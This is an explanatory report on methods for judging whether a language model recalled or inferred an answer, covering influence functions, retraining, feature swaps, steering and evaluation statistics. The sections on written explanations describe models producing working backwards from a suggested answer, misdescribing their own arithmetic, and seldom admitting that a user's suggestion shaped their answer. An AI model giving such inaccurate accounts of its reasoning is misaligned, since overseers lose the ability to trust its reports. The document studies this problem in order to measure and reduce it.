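The researchers traced the influence methods' poor results partly to averaging. A document's score combines the scores of all its tokens, but only a few of those tokens state the rule. The others add noise. The usual loss makes this worse by giving little weight to tokens that the model already predicts confidently. If *p* is the probability of the correct token:

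gradient of −log *p* = (1 − *p*) × gradient of −log[*p*/(1 − *p*)]

A token's factor is 0.01 when its probability is 0.99, and 0.5 when its probability is 0.5. If a model has memorised the library's FAQ so well that it predicts the page's "$1.40" with near certainty, that token adds very little to the page's score. The usual method can therefore miss a source because the model has memorised it well.

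Yu and colleagues removed the factor by using the loss on the right, called the *negative log-odds*. They also tried counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test, with 50 documents per function and as many misleading ones, a simple comparison of gradients found these shares of the sources:

| Loss | All tokens | Top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | 1% | 30% |
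| Negative log-odds | 35% | 100% |

Together, the two changes raised the share found by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods and sets of documents. The new loss also helped on a separate fact-tracing test, where the researchers judged the methods by removing documents and retraining.

This matters for the Command R study because Ruis and colleagues used the usual loss on both the documents and the responses. Numbers in a calculation that the model was almost certain of probably had little effect on the scores, while less predictable choices of wording would have had more. Repeating the study with the new loss, and scoring only the numbers in each response, would show whether the slope documents help with the calculation or mainly with the explanation.

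### Measuring influence on a concept

Another way to reduce the effect of wording is to replace the answer in the formula with a concept. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) represents the concept as a direction in the model's internal activity and replaces the gradient of the answer's loss with the gradient of the activity in that direction. The score then estimates how much a document strengthens the concept, whatever words the model uses to express it.

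They tested this on models that were further trained on mixtures of ordinary and harmful examples. In one case, a model gave violent advice about revenge and mentioned identity checks and free speech. Standard influence functions linked this response to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while the new method linked it to examples about criminality and conspiracy theories. Retraining without the examples that the new method ranked highest reduced harmful behaviour more than retraining without those chosen by standard influence functions.

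The new scores and the standard ones each took a little under 20 minutes to calculate for 1,000 examples, not counting the time to prepare the Hessian. A simpler version, which only measures how strongly each training example activates the concept, took 57 seconds. It worked well when the training examples resembled the test, but sometimes failed when they didn't, such as when the harmful examples were faulty solutions to math problems.

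For the library question, a researcher could in principle measure which documents strengthen the model's representation of subtracting a free allowance, but would first have to find a direction that corresponds to this step. Kowal and colleagues studied broad traits such as malice and flattery, so it is unclear how well the method would work for a single rule.

### Removing documents and retraining

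All these scores are predictions, and the stronger test is to remove the documents and train again. Ruis and colleagues did this on a small scale with a 7-billion-parameter model and 8,000 extra training examples from DROP, a reading test whose questions often require counting or arithmetic. They removed the examples with the highest scores, retrained the model five times and measured its accuracy on 50 questions. They compared the results with removing random examples and with TracIn, a method that compares gradients without a Hessian:

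| Examples removed | Random | TracIn | Influence functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 61% | 55% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 49% | 50% |
| 1,500 | 56% | 44% | 40% |
| 2,000 | 57% | 43% | 38% |

Removing the examples chosen by influence functions clearly did more damage than removing random ones. Using the Hessian gave a smaller benefit, and none at 1,000 examples. The experiment tested only the extra training data, so it does not confirm the rankings of the original training passages. The researchers say a similar test on even part of a 7-billion-parameter model's original training would be extremely expensive.

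The table alone took 60 short training runs (three methods, four amounts and five repeats). The study by Sindlinger and colleagues used 1,730 GPU-hours, with much smaller models and only one run for each version of the data.

A model can also keep giving the same answer after it is retrained without the answer's known sources. Sindlinger and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia, and it learned 659 of the facts they tested. They then removed every sentence they could identify that mentioned both halves of any of these facts, along with many that mentioned only one, and retrained the model. It still got 398 of the 659 right. The search may have missed some sources, and the model may have guessed other answers from related facts or from how often a name appears, so a correct answer after removal does not prove that the model inferred it.

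Removing training sentences can even improve other answers. The retrained model got 158 facts right that the original had got wrong. For example, the researchers say, a model trained on fewer sentences about Warsaw is less likely to mistake it for the capital of the Czech Republic.

For the library fine, a tester can learn more by removing different kinds of page in separate runs, while keeping the rule itself, and asking about several numbers of days. A model that relies on just one route should behave as follows:

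| Pages removed | Single-source recall | Inference from the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Every page that states the ten-day fine | The model no longer reliably answers $1.40 | Still $1.40, and still $2.00 for 13 days |
| Many pages that show how to charge after a free allowance | Still $1.40 for ten days | More errors for both ten and 13 days |
| The same number of random pages | Little change | Little change |

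Influence scores are useful for choosing which pages to remove before retraining, and a keyword search can add sources that the scores miss. A tester who can retrain only a small model will learn how that model reached its answer, but a larger model trained on the same pages could have reached its answer differently.

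## Evidence from inside the model and from its own account

Removing pages and retraining shows which text an answer depended on, but not how the model used it. Researchers can also examine a trained model while it answers and look for the steps that inference would require.

A model's internal activity consists of the long list of numbers that each layer produces for every token in the prompt. To apply the library's rule to a book ten days late, a model has to work out that seven days are chargeable. If a researcher found activity that represents the 7 and changed it to represent 8, and the model then answered $1.60, that would be strong evidence that the model multiplies the number of chargeable days by the daily rate.

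If altering the model's representation of the 7 changes its answer from $1.40 to $1.60, that is evidence that the model worked the answer out, because a stored $1.40 would give it no way to reach $1.60. Finding the 7 inside the model is not enough, because a model can represent a number without using it. Nor is it enough that altering the 7 makes the answer wrong, since damage to many parts of a model would also disrupt a memorised answer.

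### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, ran an experiment of this kind on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", which answers a two-hop question with Texas as the bridge entity. Many web pages mention both Dallas and Austin, so the model could also link the two cities directly, without using Texas.

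Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a *replacement model*, which imitates Claude's feed-forward layers using 30 million *features*. Each feature is active on relatively few inputs, and many correspond to a recognisable concept. The researchers worked out what a feature represents from the texts that activate it and the tokens it makes more probable. They then calculated how much the active features contributed to one another and to the answer, and grouped similar features by hand.

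Researchers found a two-step route to the answer "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while the word "capital" activated features that promote the names of capitals. Together, the Texas and capital features made "Austin" more probable. The Dallas features also had a direct link to features that promote "Austin", bypassing the Texas features.

These routes describe the replacement model, so the researchers checked them by changing the activity in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote capitals, Claude completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

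For the swap experiment, they first analysed the same question about Oakland and identified the features for California. They then went back to the Dallas question, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. Claude answered "Sacramento". They repeated this with other places, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives these probabilities for the top answer:

| Features that replaced Texas | Top answer | Probability |
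|---|---|---|
| None | Austin | 98% |
| California | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | Victoria | 92% |
| China | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | Constantinople | 93% |

The researchers had to activate the features for the last three swaps at eight times their normal strength, compared with twice for California and Georgia.

Training documents are very unlikely to name Constantinople as the capital of the state containing Dallas. The swaps are therefore strong evidence that Claude can look up the capital of whatever place its internal activity represents at this step, and that the Texas features help determine its usual answer.

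These experiments do not measure how much the direct link contributed to "Austin". The researchers pushed the Texas features to minus twice their normal value, which may have been enough to overwhelm the direct link. If they had only switched these features off, Claude might still have answered "Austin" some of the time.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, leaves out the direct link and describes Claude as combining independent facts "rather than regurgitating a memorized response". The full paper concludes that Claude used both the direct link and two-step reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes in almost every prompt they studied. When Claude named basketball as Michael Jordan's sport, for example, it used both features specific to Jordan and features that promote the name of any sport. An answer may therefore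 be partly recalled and partly inferred.

The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from the successes. Even a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of human work. Failing to find a two-step route is weak evidence of recall, because the method misses much of what a model computes.

### Reading out the bridge entity

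*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024), which introduced SOCRATES, used Patchscopes, a simpler method that makes it possible to look for bridge entities in many questions. Patchscopes copies the activity from one point in a prompt into a different prompt and lets the model continue from there. If the activity at the end of "the year Scarlett Johansson was born" makes the model write "1984", that activity probably represents the year.

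The researchers applied this to Mistral 7B, using questions for which the model had learned both facts. The bridge entity appeared more often when it was a country than when it was a year. Models also answer the country questions far more accurately, so a plausible explanation is that they often fail the year questions at the first step, before they have a usable representation of the year.

This evidence is weaker than the Dallas swap because the researchers did not change the bridge entity to see whether the answer followed. They also compared only two types of question. Years may simply be harder to read out than countries, for example if the model has to write a year as several tokens.

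Yang and colleagues also followed OLMo 7B through 557 saved stages of its training. The training text is public, so they could confirm that the entity a question starts from and its answer never appeared together in any training sequence. For 110 questions, the model could recall both facts at some stage, and it answered 13 of these questions correctly at some point. In 12 of those 13 cases, it learned the separate facts before it began to answer the two-hop question, as we would expect if it was combining them.

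### Separating recall from cues and guesses

Studies of how models recall facts often average internal activity over many correct answers. This can mislead, because some of those answers are guesses or come from cues such as a Swedish-sounding name. Saynova and colleagues developed PRISM, a method that sorts examples into four groups before the activity is analysed. They built separate sets of examples for GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models, because each model has learned different facts.

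They then used *causal tracing* to find which parts of the model mattered for each group. This method corrupts the model's representation of the subject, such as "Astrid Lindgren", which makes the original answer less probable. It then restores the original activity in one place at a time and measures how much of the lost probability returns. These are the results for GPT-2 XL:

| Group | How the researchers chose examples | Where restoring activity mattered most |
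|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Correct answers about well-known subjects, stable under rewording, with no obvious cue | Middle layers, at the last token of the subject |
| Heuristics | Stable answers about invented subjects, with a cue such as the form of a name | No place stood out |
| Guesswork | Answers of the right type that changed with the wording | Late layers, at the last token of the prompt |
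| Ordinary text | Wikipedia sentences in which the next word is not a fact | Late layers, at the last token of the prompt |

Earlier researchers had found that the middle layers mattered most and concluded that models look up facts there. PRISM supports this for exact recall. But the same pattern appeared when Saynova and colleagues combined 330 examples of exact recall with 340 of heuristics and 330 of guesswork. The heuristics and guesswork examples, about two-thirds of the mixture, did not show the pattern when the researchers analysed them separately. Someone who saw only the average could wrongly conclude that the model had looked up all 1,000 answers. Saynova and colleagues claim only that a mixture can reproduce the earlier results, not that the earlier studies made this mistake.

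A second method gave similar results. Blocking the last token of the prompt from receiving information from the subject lowered the probability of the answer by up to about 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesswork and 7% for ordinary text.

A small classifier could also identify the group from the causal tracing results 72% to 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. A tester might use a similar classifier to check whether a model recalled Lindgren's birthplace or guessed it from her name. It would not help with the library fine example, because PRISM has no group for answers that a model infers from a rule.

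Exact recall in PRISM also differs from single-source recall. The researchers used Wikipedia page views to find facts that a model had probably memorised, and facts about popular subjects usually appear in many documents.

### A direction linked to reasoning

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a more general signal. They gave models two sets of questions, one that seemed to require reasoning and one that seemed to require memory. They recorded the activity at the last token of each question and calculated, for each layer:

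*r* = average activity on reasoning questions − average activity on memory questions

If the activity had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for reasoning and (1, 1) for memory, *r* would be (2, 0). Real models have thousands of numbers at each point, but *r* is still a single direction along which the two sets differ.

The reasoning questions included school mathematics problems in several languages, and the memory questions included trivia and Chinese humanities questions. For MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects, GPT-4o scored each question from 0 (pure recall) to 1 (multi-step reasoning), and the researchers split the questions at 0.5.

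They then *steered* the models by adding a multiple of *r* to the activity *h* while the model answered:

*h′* = *h* + α*r*

They used a positive α for reasoning questions and a negative α for memory questions, and chose its size on separate practice questions. Accuracy changed as follows:

| Model | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro, memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.2% to 33.5% | 49.0% to 53.1% | 41.1% to 48.3% |
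| Gemma 2 9B | 29.2% to 44.7% | 61.9% to 63.5% | 37.5% to 50.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 20.8% to 21.7% | 35.1% to 36.2% | 37.8% to 43.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 11.3% to 16.5% | 11.5% to 12.3% | 19.4% to 25.0% |

Another experiment gives more direct evidence about recall. GSM-Symbolic takes 100 problems from GSM8K and produces 50 versions of each with new numbers and other details. When the researchers suppressed the direction, accuracy fell more on the new versions than on the original problems, and mild suppression slightly raised accuracy on the originals. They suggest that the models had seen GSM8K in training and partly relied on memory. That would explain the difference, but the rise on the originals was small enough that it could also be due to chance.

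### Whether the direction tracks the type of question

The main problem is that the labels describe the questions, not how the models answered them. GPT-4o was instructed to add 0.5 to a question's score if it contained numbers and 0.3 for each calculation it required. The library question contains numbers and requires a subtraction and a multiplication, so it would get the maximum score of 1 and count as a reasoning question, even for a model that had memorised $1.40 from the FAQ.

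Hong and colleagues argue that the direction captures more than surface patterns, because it separates the two sets across subjects, answer formats and languages. This makes a simple difference in vocabulary a less likely explanation. But mathematics problems contain numbers in every language, so the direction could still represent something like "this question needs a calculation".

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) shows how easily surface features can separate such questions. In Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, a single direction distinguished 200 mathematics problems from 200 trivia questions with 99.75% accuracy. A classifier that used only the words in the questions reached 96%, even though Nabi had roughly matched the two sets for length.

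Nabi also compared this model with a version that had gone through reinforcement learning. The two types of question were still perfectly separable, but the direction that separated them had an average cosine similarity of only 0.45 to the old one, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A direction found in one version of a model may therefore not work in the next.

The steering results are harder to dismiss, especially Gemma's 15-point gain. But steering might help by changing how a model sets out its answer, not whether it recalls or infers. Steering along random directions is a useful control, which Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) used in a study of three kinds of reasoning, *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. Their chosen directions recovered 40.0% accuracy, against an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions, a difference that chance could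 easily explain (*p* = 0.286). Hong and colleagues do not report a random-direction control.

Sahoo and colleagues also removed the information about which dataset each question came from, and found that the activity no longer distinguished the three kinds of reasoning. This result is much less informative because each kind of reasoning came from its own dataset, so removing the dataset information also removed the labels they were trying to predict.

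A better test for recall would use questions that look alike. Researchers could write 200 questions about library fines, choose 100 at random and train a model on their answers. Because the split is random, wording could not explain a systematic difference in the model's internal activity between the two halves. The difference might still reflect only that the trained questions were familiar. To rule that out, the researchers would have to change the activity and see whether the model stopped repeating stored answers and started calculating.

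### What a written explanation shows

Asking the model to show its working is much easier. If it writes "(10 − 3) × $0.20 = $1.40", it may have calculated the fine, or it may have recalled $1.40 and written a calculation that leads to it.

Writing out a chain of thought can help models answer two-hop questions. Lindsey and colleagues compared what Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote with its internal activity. On a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the activity matched the written working and included an intermediate step, finding the square root of 64. On a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, the written working described a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one in the activity. They acknowledge that their method could have missed it.

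The researchers then told the model that a person had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The last step of the problem was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards, divided 4 by 5 and gave the cosine as 0.8. When they suggested a different final answer, the model produced working that led to that answer instead. On the square-root problem, it gave the correct result whatever they suggested.

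The experiment shows that a model can produce plausible working backwards from an answer it has been given. A model that recalls $1.40 could do the same, but the experiment does not show this, because the target was in the prompt.

A model's false explanation of how it got an answer does not prove that it recalled the answer. Anthropic reports that Claude adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit, but when asked how it got 95, it describes carrying the 1. Claude did calculate the answer, but not in the way it described. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations but had to develop its own method of doing it.

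A tester can check whether a model uses its written steps by editing them. For example, if the model has written that seven days are chargeable, the tester can change "seven" to "eight" and let the model continue. An answer of $1.60 shows that the model used the edited step. If the answer is still $1.40, the model may have reached it beforehand, or it may have detected the error and corrected it.

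### Training a model to report what it relied on

Developers could also train models to give more accurate accounts. Zhou, Sang and colleagues tested this in *Did the Model Use That?* (October 2026) with information in the prompt, such as a user's suggestion, a search result or another AI's answer. They wanted models to name a piece of information only if the answer depended on it.

To find out whether it did, they removed the information and asked again. Suppose a user writes, "I think the fine is $1.40," and the model answers $1.40. The researchers ask the same question four more times without the suggestion:

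| Times the model answers $1.40 without the suggestion | Label |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | The answer depended on the suggestion |
| 2 | Unclear, so left out |
| 3 or 4 | The answer did not depend on the suggestion |

They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of how often a model names information that mattered and how often it leaves out information that didn't. A model scores 0.50 if it always names the suggestion or if it never does.

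Eleven leading models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on users' suggestions. Nine of them named the suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it had determined the answer. GPT-5 mini named it in 71% of those cases, but also in 65% of the cases where the suggestion had made no difference.

The researchers trained each model on its own reasoning and answers, changing only its final statement of what it had relied on to match the label. After Qwen3-8B was trained on four types of information, its balanced accuracy on users' suggestions rose from 0.49 to 0.86. When the researchers shuffled the labels between examples, accuracy stayed at 0.50, so the improvement did not come just from practising the format.

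The hardest cases are where the answer agrees with the suggestion, because the model might have given that answer anyway. Qwen3-8B's score on these also started at 0.49, and it rose to 0.77. The model had learned something about when its answers depended on a suggestion, beyond whether the two matched.

Training the chain of thought did not have this effect on the final answer. When Zhou and colleagues trained another copy to acknowledge the suggestion in its chain of thought, the chain of thought scored 0.74, but the statement in the final answer still scored 0.50.

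### Why this does not carry over to training documents

A statement from the model such as "I relied on the library's FAQ" would be very useful if accurate. But a model that can report that it used a suggestion in the prompt may be unable to report that it used a page from its training data.

One reason is that the suggestion is still in the prompt when the model writes its statement, so Qwen3-8B could compare the suggestion with its answer and judge whether it would have known the answer anyway. The FAQ is not there to compare, and training on it changed the model's parameters without necessarily leaving a record of which page caused which change. A model might cite the FAQ because it remembers that the FAQ states the fine, even if it learned the fine elsewhere or calculated it.

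The labels would also be much harder to obtain. Removing a suggestion takes a few extra runs of the same model, while removing a training page means retraining it. Influence functions take less compute than retraining, but their errors would become errors in the labels.

Researchers would also have to remove all copies of a page together. Otherwise, by Zhou and colleagues' definition, a model that recalled the fine from thirty copies of the FAQ would count as not relying on any of them.

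Even within prompts, the skill transferred only partly. Training on all four types of information improved Qwen3-8B's reports about claims of expertise, which it had not practised on, by 0.11, but improved its reports about notes in the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) by only 0.01. Training it on users' suggestions alone lowered its balanced accuracy on the output of software tools from 0.72 to 0.53, because it had learned to name either the user's suggestion or nothing.

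Zhou and colleagues did not test training documents, but researchers could do so on a small scale. They could invent 200 libraries and give a model extra training on pages that state some of their fines. They could then retrain it, leaving out one page and its copies at a time, to see which answers change. Next, they could train the model to report which answers depended on a page, and test it on libraries left out of that training. The test should include both fines the model can calculate from a stated rule and fines it can only recall, because otherwise the model could score well by naming a page every time.

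## Weighing several tests together

No single test settles how a model reached an answer, so an investigator should run several and decide beforehand what each result would mean. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, because the definition limits what they can claim afterwards. For the library fine, an investigator could claim that the model *can* infer such an answer, that it *usually* infers answers to questions of this kind, or that it inferred *this* answer.

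### One rule from start to finish

Suppose an investigator asks a model each question about the library 20 times. These results are illustrative:

| Step | Question | Right answer | Result | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ten days late, rule not stated | $1.40 | 20 of 20 | A starting point, but no evidence about the route |
| Paraphrase | The same in other words | $1.40 | 19 of 20 | The model does not depend on the exact wording |
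| New cases | 5, 13 and 24 days late, rule not stated | $0.40, $2.00, $4.20 | 54 of 60 | The model probably has the rule and applies it |
| Comprehension check | Five free days, four days late | Nothing | 20 of 20 | The model understands the altered rule |
| Altered rule | Five free days, 13 days late | $1.60 | 17 of 20; the rest $2.00 | The model can follow a stated rule, with some default-rule errors |
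| Renamed version | Invented library, 3 tallets a day after four free days, ten days late | 18 tallets | 18 of 20 | The model can do this without any stored fact about a real library |
| Corpus search | Pages that state any of these fines | – | Only the FAQ, for ten days | Recall is possible for $1.40 but unlikely for the new cases |

The new cases are the most informative about the original question because their prompts, like the original prompt, don't supply the rule. A model that had stored only "$1.40" could not answer them, and the search found no page that answers them. The altered and renamed versions supply the rule, so a model could pass them and still have recalled $1.40 as the answer to the original question.

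If the model instead passed the altered-rule test but failed the new cases, it could apply a rule given in the prompt but would not seem to know the library's own rule. Recall would then be the more likely source of its $1.40 answer.

### Comparing pairs of questions

These results concern one library. To learn about rules of this kind in general, the investigator could write 200 pairs of questions about different rules, such as parking charges and phone allowances. In each pair, the original uses the real rule and a case whose answer is online. The variant changes both the rule and the case. Both versions state the rule, so that the variant doesn't give the model extra help. These counts are illustrative:

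| | Variant right | Variant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 110 | 60 |
| Original wrong | 10 | 20 |

The model is right on 170 originals (85%) and 120 variants (60%), a gap of 25 percentage points. *McNemar's test* checks whether chance could explain the gap. It ignores the 130 pairs in which both answers were right or both were wrong. If the change made no difference, each of the other 70 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and about 35 would fall on each side. The test measures how far the counts are from that:

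z = (60 − 10) / √(60 + 10) = 50 / 8.37 ≈ 6

Researchers usually call a z above 1.96 or below −1.96 statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce a z that extreme less than 5% of the time. It would produce a z of 6 or more less than once in a hundred million tries.

*Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) recommends reporting the two kinds of change separately, because a net gap can hide them. If 60 pairs had gone one way and 58 the other, the gap would be only one point, but the model would be very unstable.

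With few pairs, the choice of formula matters. If seven pairs go one way and one goes the other, the formula above gives *p* = 0.034, while an exact calculation gives 0.070. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake found in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (2013) that the exact version is too cautious. They recommend the mid-*p* test, a compromise that gives 0.039 here.

### Matching difficulty

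A z of 6 rules out chance, but the variants might be harder than the originals. Whether they are is the main dispute over *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), a test with 50 new versions of each of 100 school problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, found that most did worse on the new versions, and concluded that language models do not reason formally.

ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* points out that some of the new numbers were larger. One original problem involved 62 toys, but its new versions had between 100 and 500. The article estimates that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in this problem right 82.1% of the time with the new numbers, and 86.6% with a range that included the old ones. This 4.5-point difference is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points, although it comes from a single problem. For Llama 3 8B, the estimated difference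 was 0.8 points.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, confirmed that the new versions had larger numbers overall. They retested 20 of the models and found a significant change in accuracy for eight. Four of those changes were no longer significant once they adjusted for the size of the numbers. The other 12 models may still have had small drops, since 100 original problems are too few to detect them reliably.

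Mirzadeh and colleagues reported significant differences for nearly all their models. But their test treated each model's score on the 100 original questions as exact, when that score varies by chance, as it would on any set of 100. By the same test, about three-quarters of the 50 new sets would differ "significantly" from the average of the rest.

A variant can also be ambiguous. *GSM-Symbolic* added details meant to be irrelevant to some problems, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated this with newly written details and three models, including GPT-4o. GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of the 945 details as irrelevant, and on the problems with those details, the models' accuracy fell by at most two percentage points. But a language-model filter may also remove the details most likely to mislead language models, so people should check a sample.

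### Repeated answers are not new questions

Asking about one library 20 times doesn't produce 20 independent items. A model that has memorised the fine will be right nearly every time, and its 20 correct answers don't show how it handles other rules. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against pooling such answers as if they were separate questions.

Related questions cause the same problem. Miller's example is MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Treating all 2,500 versions as independent gave a standard error (the usual measure of how far chance might shift an average) of 0.86 points. Grouping the versions of each problem raised it to 1.62 points.

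Paraphrases of a question are related in much the same way, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions. For the 200 rules, a program would draw 200 at random, allowing repeats, keep all the versions and answers for each rule together, and recalculate the gap. After a few thousand rounds, the range containing the middle 95% of the gaps shows how uncertain the result is.

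Asking each question several times reduces the noise from a model's varying responses. Miller works through a comparison of two models on 198 questions, and the same formula applies to two versions of each question. The smallest gap that the study has an 80% chance of detecting falls from 13.2 points with one answer per question to 7.5 points with ten. McNemar's test requires a single right or wrong result for each version, so an investigator with ten answers per version should instead average them and analyse the difference within each pair.

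*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Asking the same questions repeatedly can make the first estimate very precise, but a claim about what a model usually does depends on the second, and after enough repeats only more questions improve that estimate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) add in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual error bars tend to be far too small for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

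### Sorting the errors in advance

Recall, habit and weak arithmetic could all contribute to the 25-point gap. The investigator should therefore sort the wrong answers into categories, and write the categories down before seeing any answers. Otherwise it is easy to fit an odd answer to a favoured explanation. The numbers in each variant should also give each kind of error a different result. Here is an illustrative count for the 60 pairs in which only the original was right:

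| Error on the variant | How to recognise it | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Stored answer | It matches the published answer to the original | 9 |
| Default-rule error | It applies the real rule correctly to the new case | 33 |
| Arithmetic slip | The working uses the altered rule but miscalculates | 11 |
| Objection | The model disputes the altered rule | 4 |
| Other or unreadable | None of the above | 3 |

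Only nine of these errors suggest single-source recall. In most of the others, the model inferred an answer from the wrong rule or made a mistake while using the right one.

Causes also differ between models. Długosz and colleagues found that phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote code and a computer did the arithmetic, which suggests that its weakness was calculation. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, the only explanation they found was patterns learned in training.

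### Likelihood ratios

A *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a result favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the result if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. These figures are illustrative:

| Test | Pass rate under inference | Pass rate under recall | Ratio for a pass | Ratio for a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 90% | 60% | 90/60 = 1.5 | 10/40 = 0.25 |
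| Altered rule | 80% | 10% | 80/10 = 8 | 20/90 ≈ 0.22 |

To combine the tests, the investigator multiplies the starting odds by each ratio. If inference and recall seem equally likely at first, the odds are 1 to 1, and passing both tests changes them to:

1 × 1.5 × 8 = 12 to 1, or 12/13 ≈ 92% for inference

If the model passed only the paraphrase test, the probability that it inferred the answer would be 60%. If it failed that test, the probability of recall would be 80%, so on these figures the test is more informative when the model fails.

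Investigators can estimate the pass rates from models whose route they already know, such as the small models that Schaeffer and colleagues trained on a mathematics test the models could not solve. A rate measured on a small model may be wrong for a leading one, so it is sensible to try a range of rates. For example, if models that recall the answer pass the altered-rule test 40% of the time, the test's ratio falls from 8 to 2, and the probability that a model passing both tests inferred its answer is only 75%.

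### Tests that share a cause

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the tests are independent given the hypothesis. Among models that recall the answer, passing one test must not change the chance of passing another, and the same must hold among models that infer it.

Suppose the investigator tries three altered rules, with four, five and six free days, and each test has a ratio of 8. The library may once have published a table of fines under several proposed rules, and a model that had memorised it would pass all three tests. If any model that passes one test always passes the others, the three together give no more evidence than one, and the odds for inference are 8 to 1, or 89%. Multiplying the ratios in that case would overstate the odds as 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 to 1, or 99.8%.

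*Defining the True Sensitivity of Culture for the Diagnosis of Melioidosis* measured this effect in five tests for a bacterial infection. If the tests had been independent given whether a patient was infected, about 49 patients would have been expected to test positive on all five, but 69 did.

When two test results are strongly correlated, a cautious approach is to count only one of them, as *Honey authenticity* suggests for forensic tests of honey. The investigator could also run both tests on models known to rely on recall and measure how often those models pass both.

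Defining "recall" in these calculations is a harder problem. The 10% pass rate fits a model that can't apply the rule at all. A model that can apply the rule but happened to recall $1.40 would pass the altered-rule test about as often as one that had calculated $1.40. The ratio is then 80/80 = 1, and the result is not evidence of how the model reached its original answer.

### Which claim the tests support

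The same result can therefore be strong evidence for one claim and no evidence for another:

| Claim | Tests that bear on it |
|---|---|
| The model can infer such answers | New cases, altered rules and renamed versions |
| It usually infers answers to this kind of question | The same tests on a representative sample of questions, with paired comparisons and sorted errors |
| It inferred this answer | A search for a source, retraining without the source, or changes to the model's internal activity |

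To test whether a model can infer an answer from a rule, the investigator should use the prompts that bring out its best performance, since a poor prompt can hide an ability. To test whether it usually does so, the prompts should resemble the ones people ordinarily use. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science similarly distinguishes measuring what a model can do from measuring how it performs in practice.

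In the illustrative set of 200 pairs, the model answered 120 variants correctly, which is good evidence that it can apply rules of this kind. It answered 170 originals correctly, and in 110 of those pairs (65%) it also answered the variant correctly. This doesn't show that it inferred 65% of its correct original answers, because it may have recalled some originals and calculated their variants, or calculated some originals and made mistakes on their variants. As with two-hop questions, it is better to compare equally difficult questions with and without a source in the training data.

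The third claim is the hardest to establish for the library, because the search found the FAQ. If a thorough search had found no source, single-source recall would be unlikely. To establish it now, the investigator would have to retrain the model or alter its internal activity. Without either experiment, the investigator can report that the model can calculate the fine, but not that it did so when it answered $1.40.
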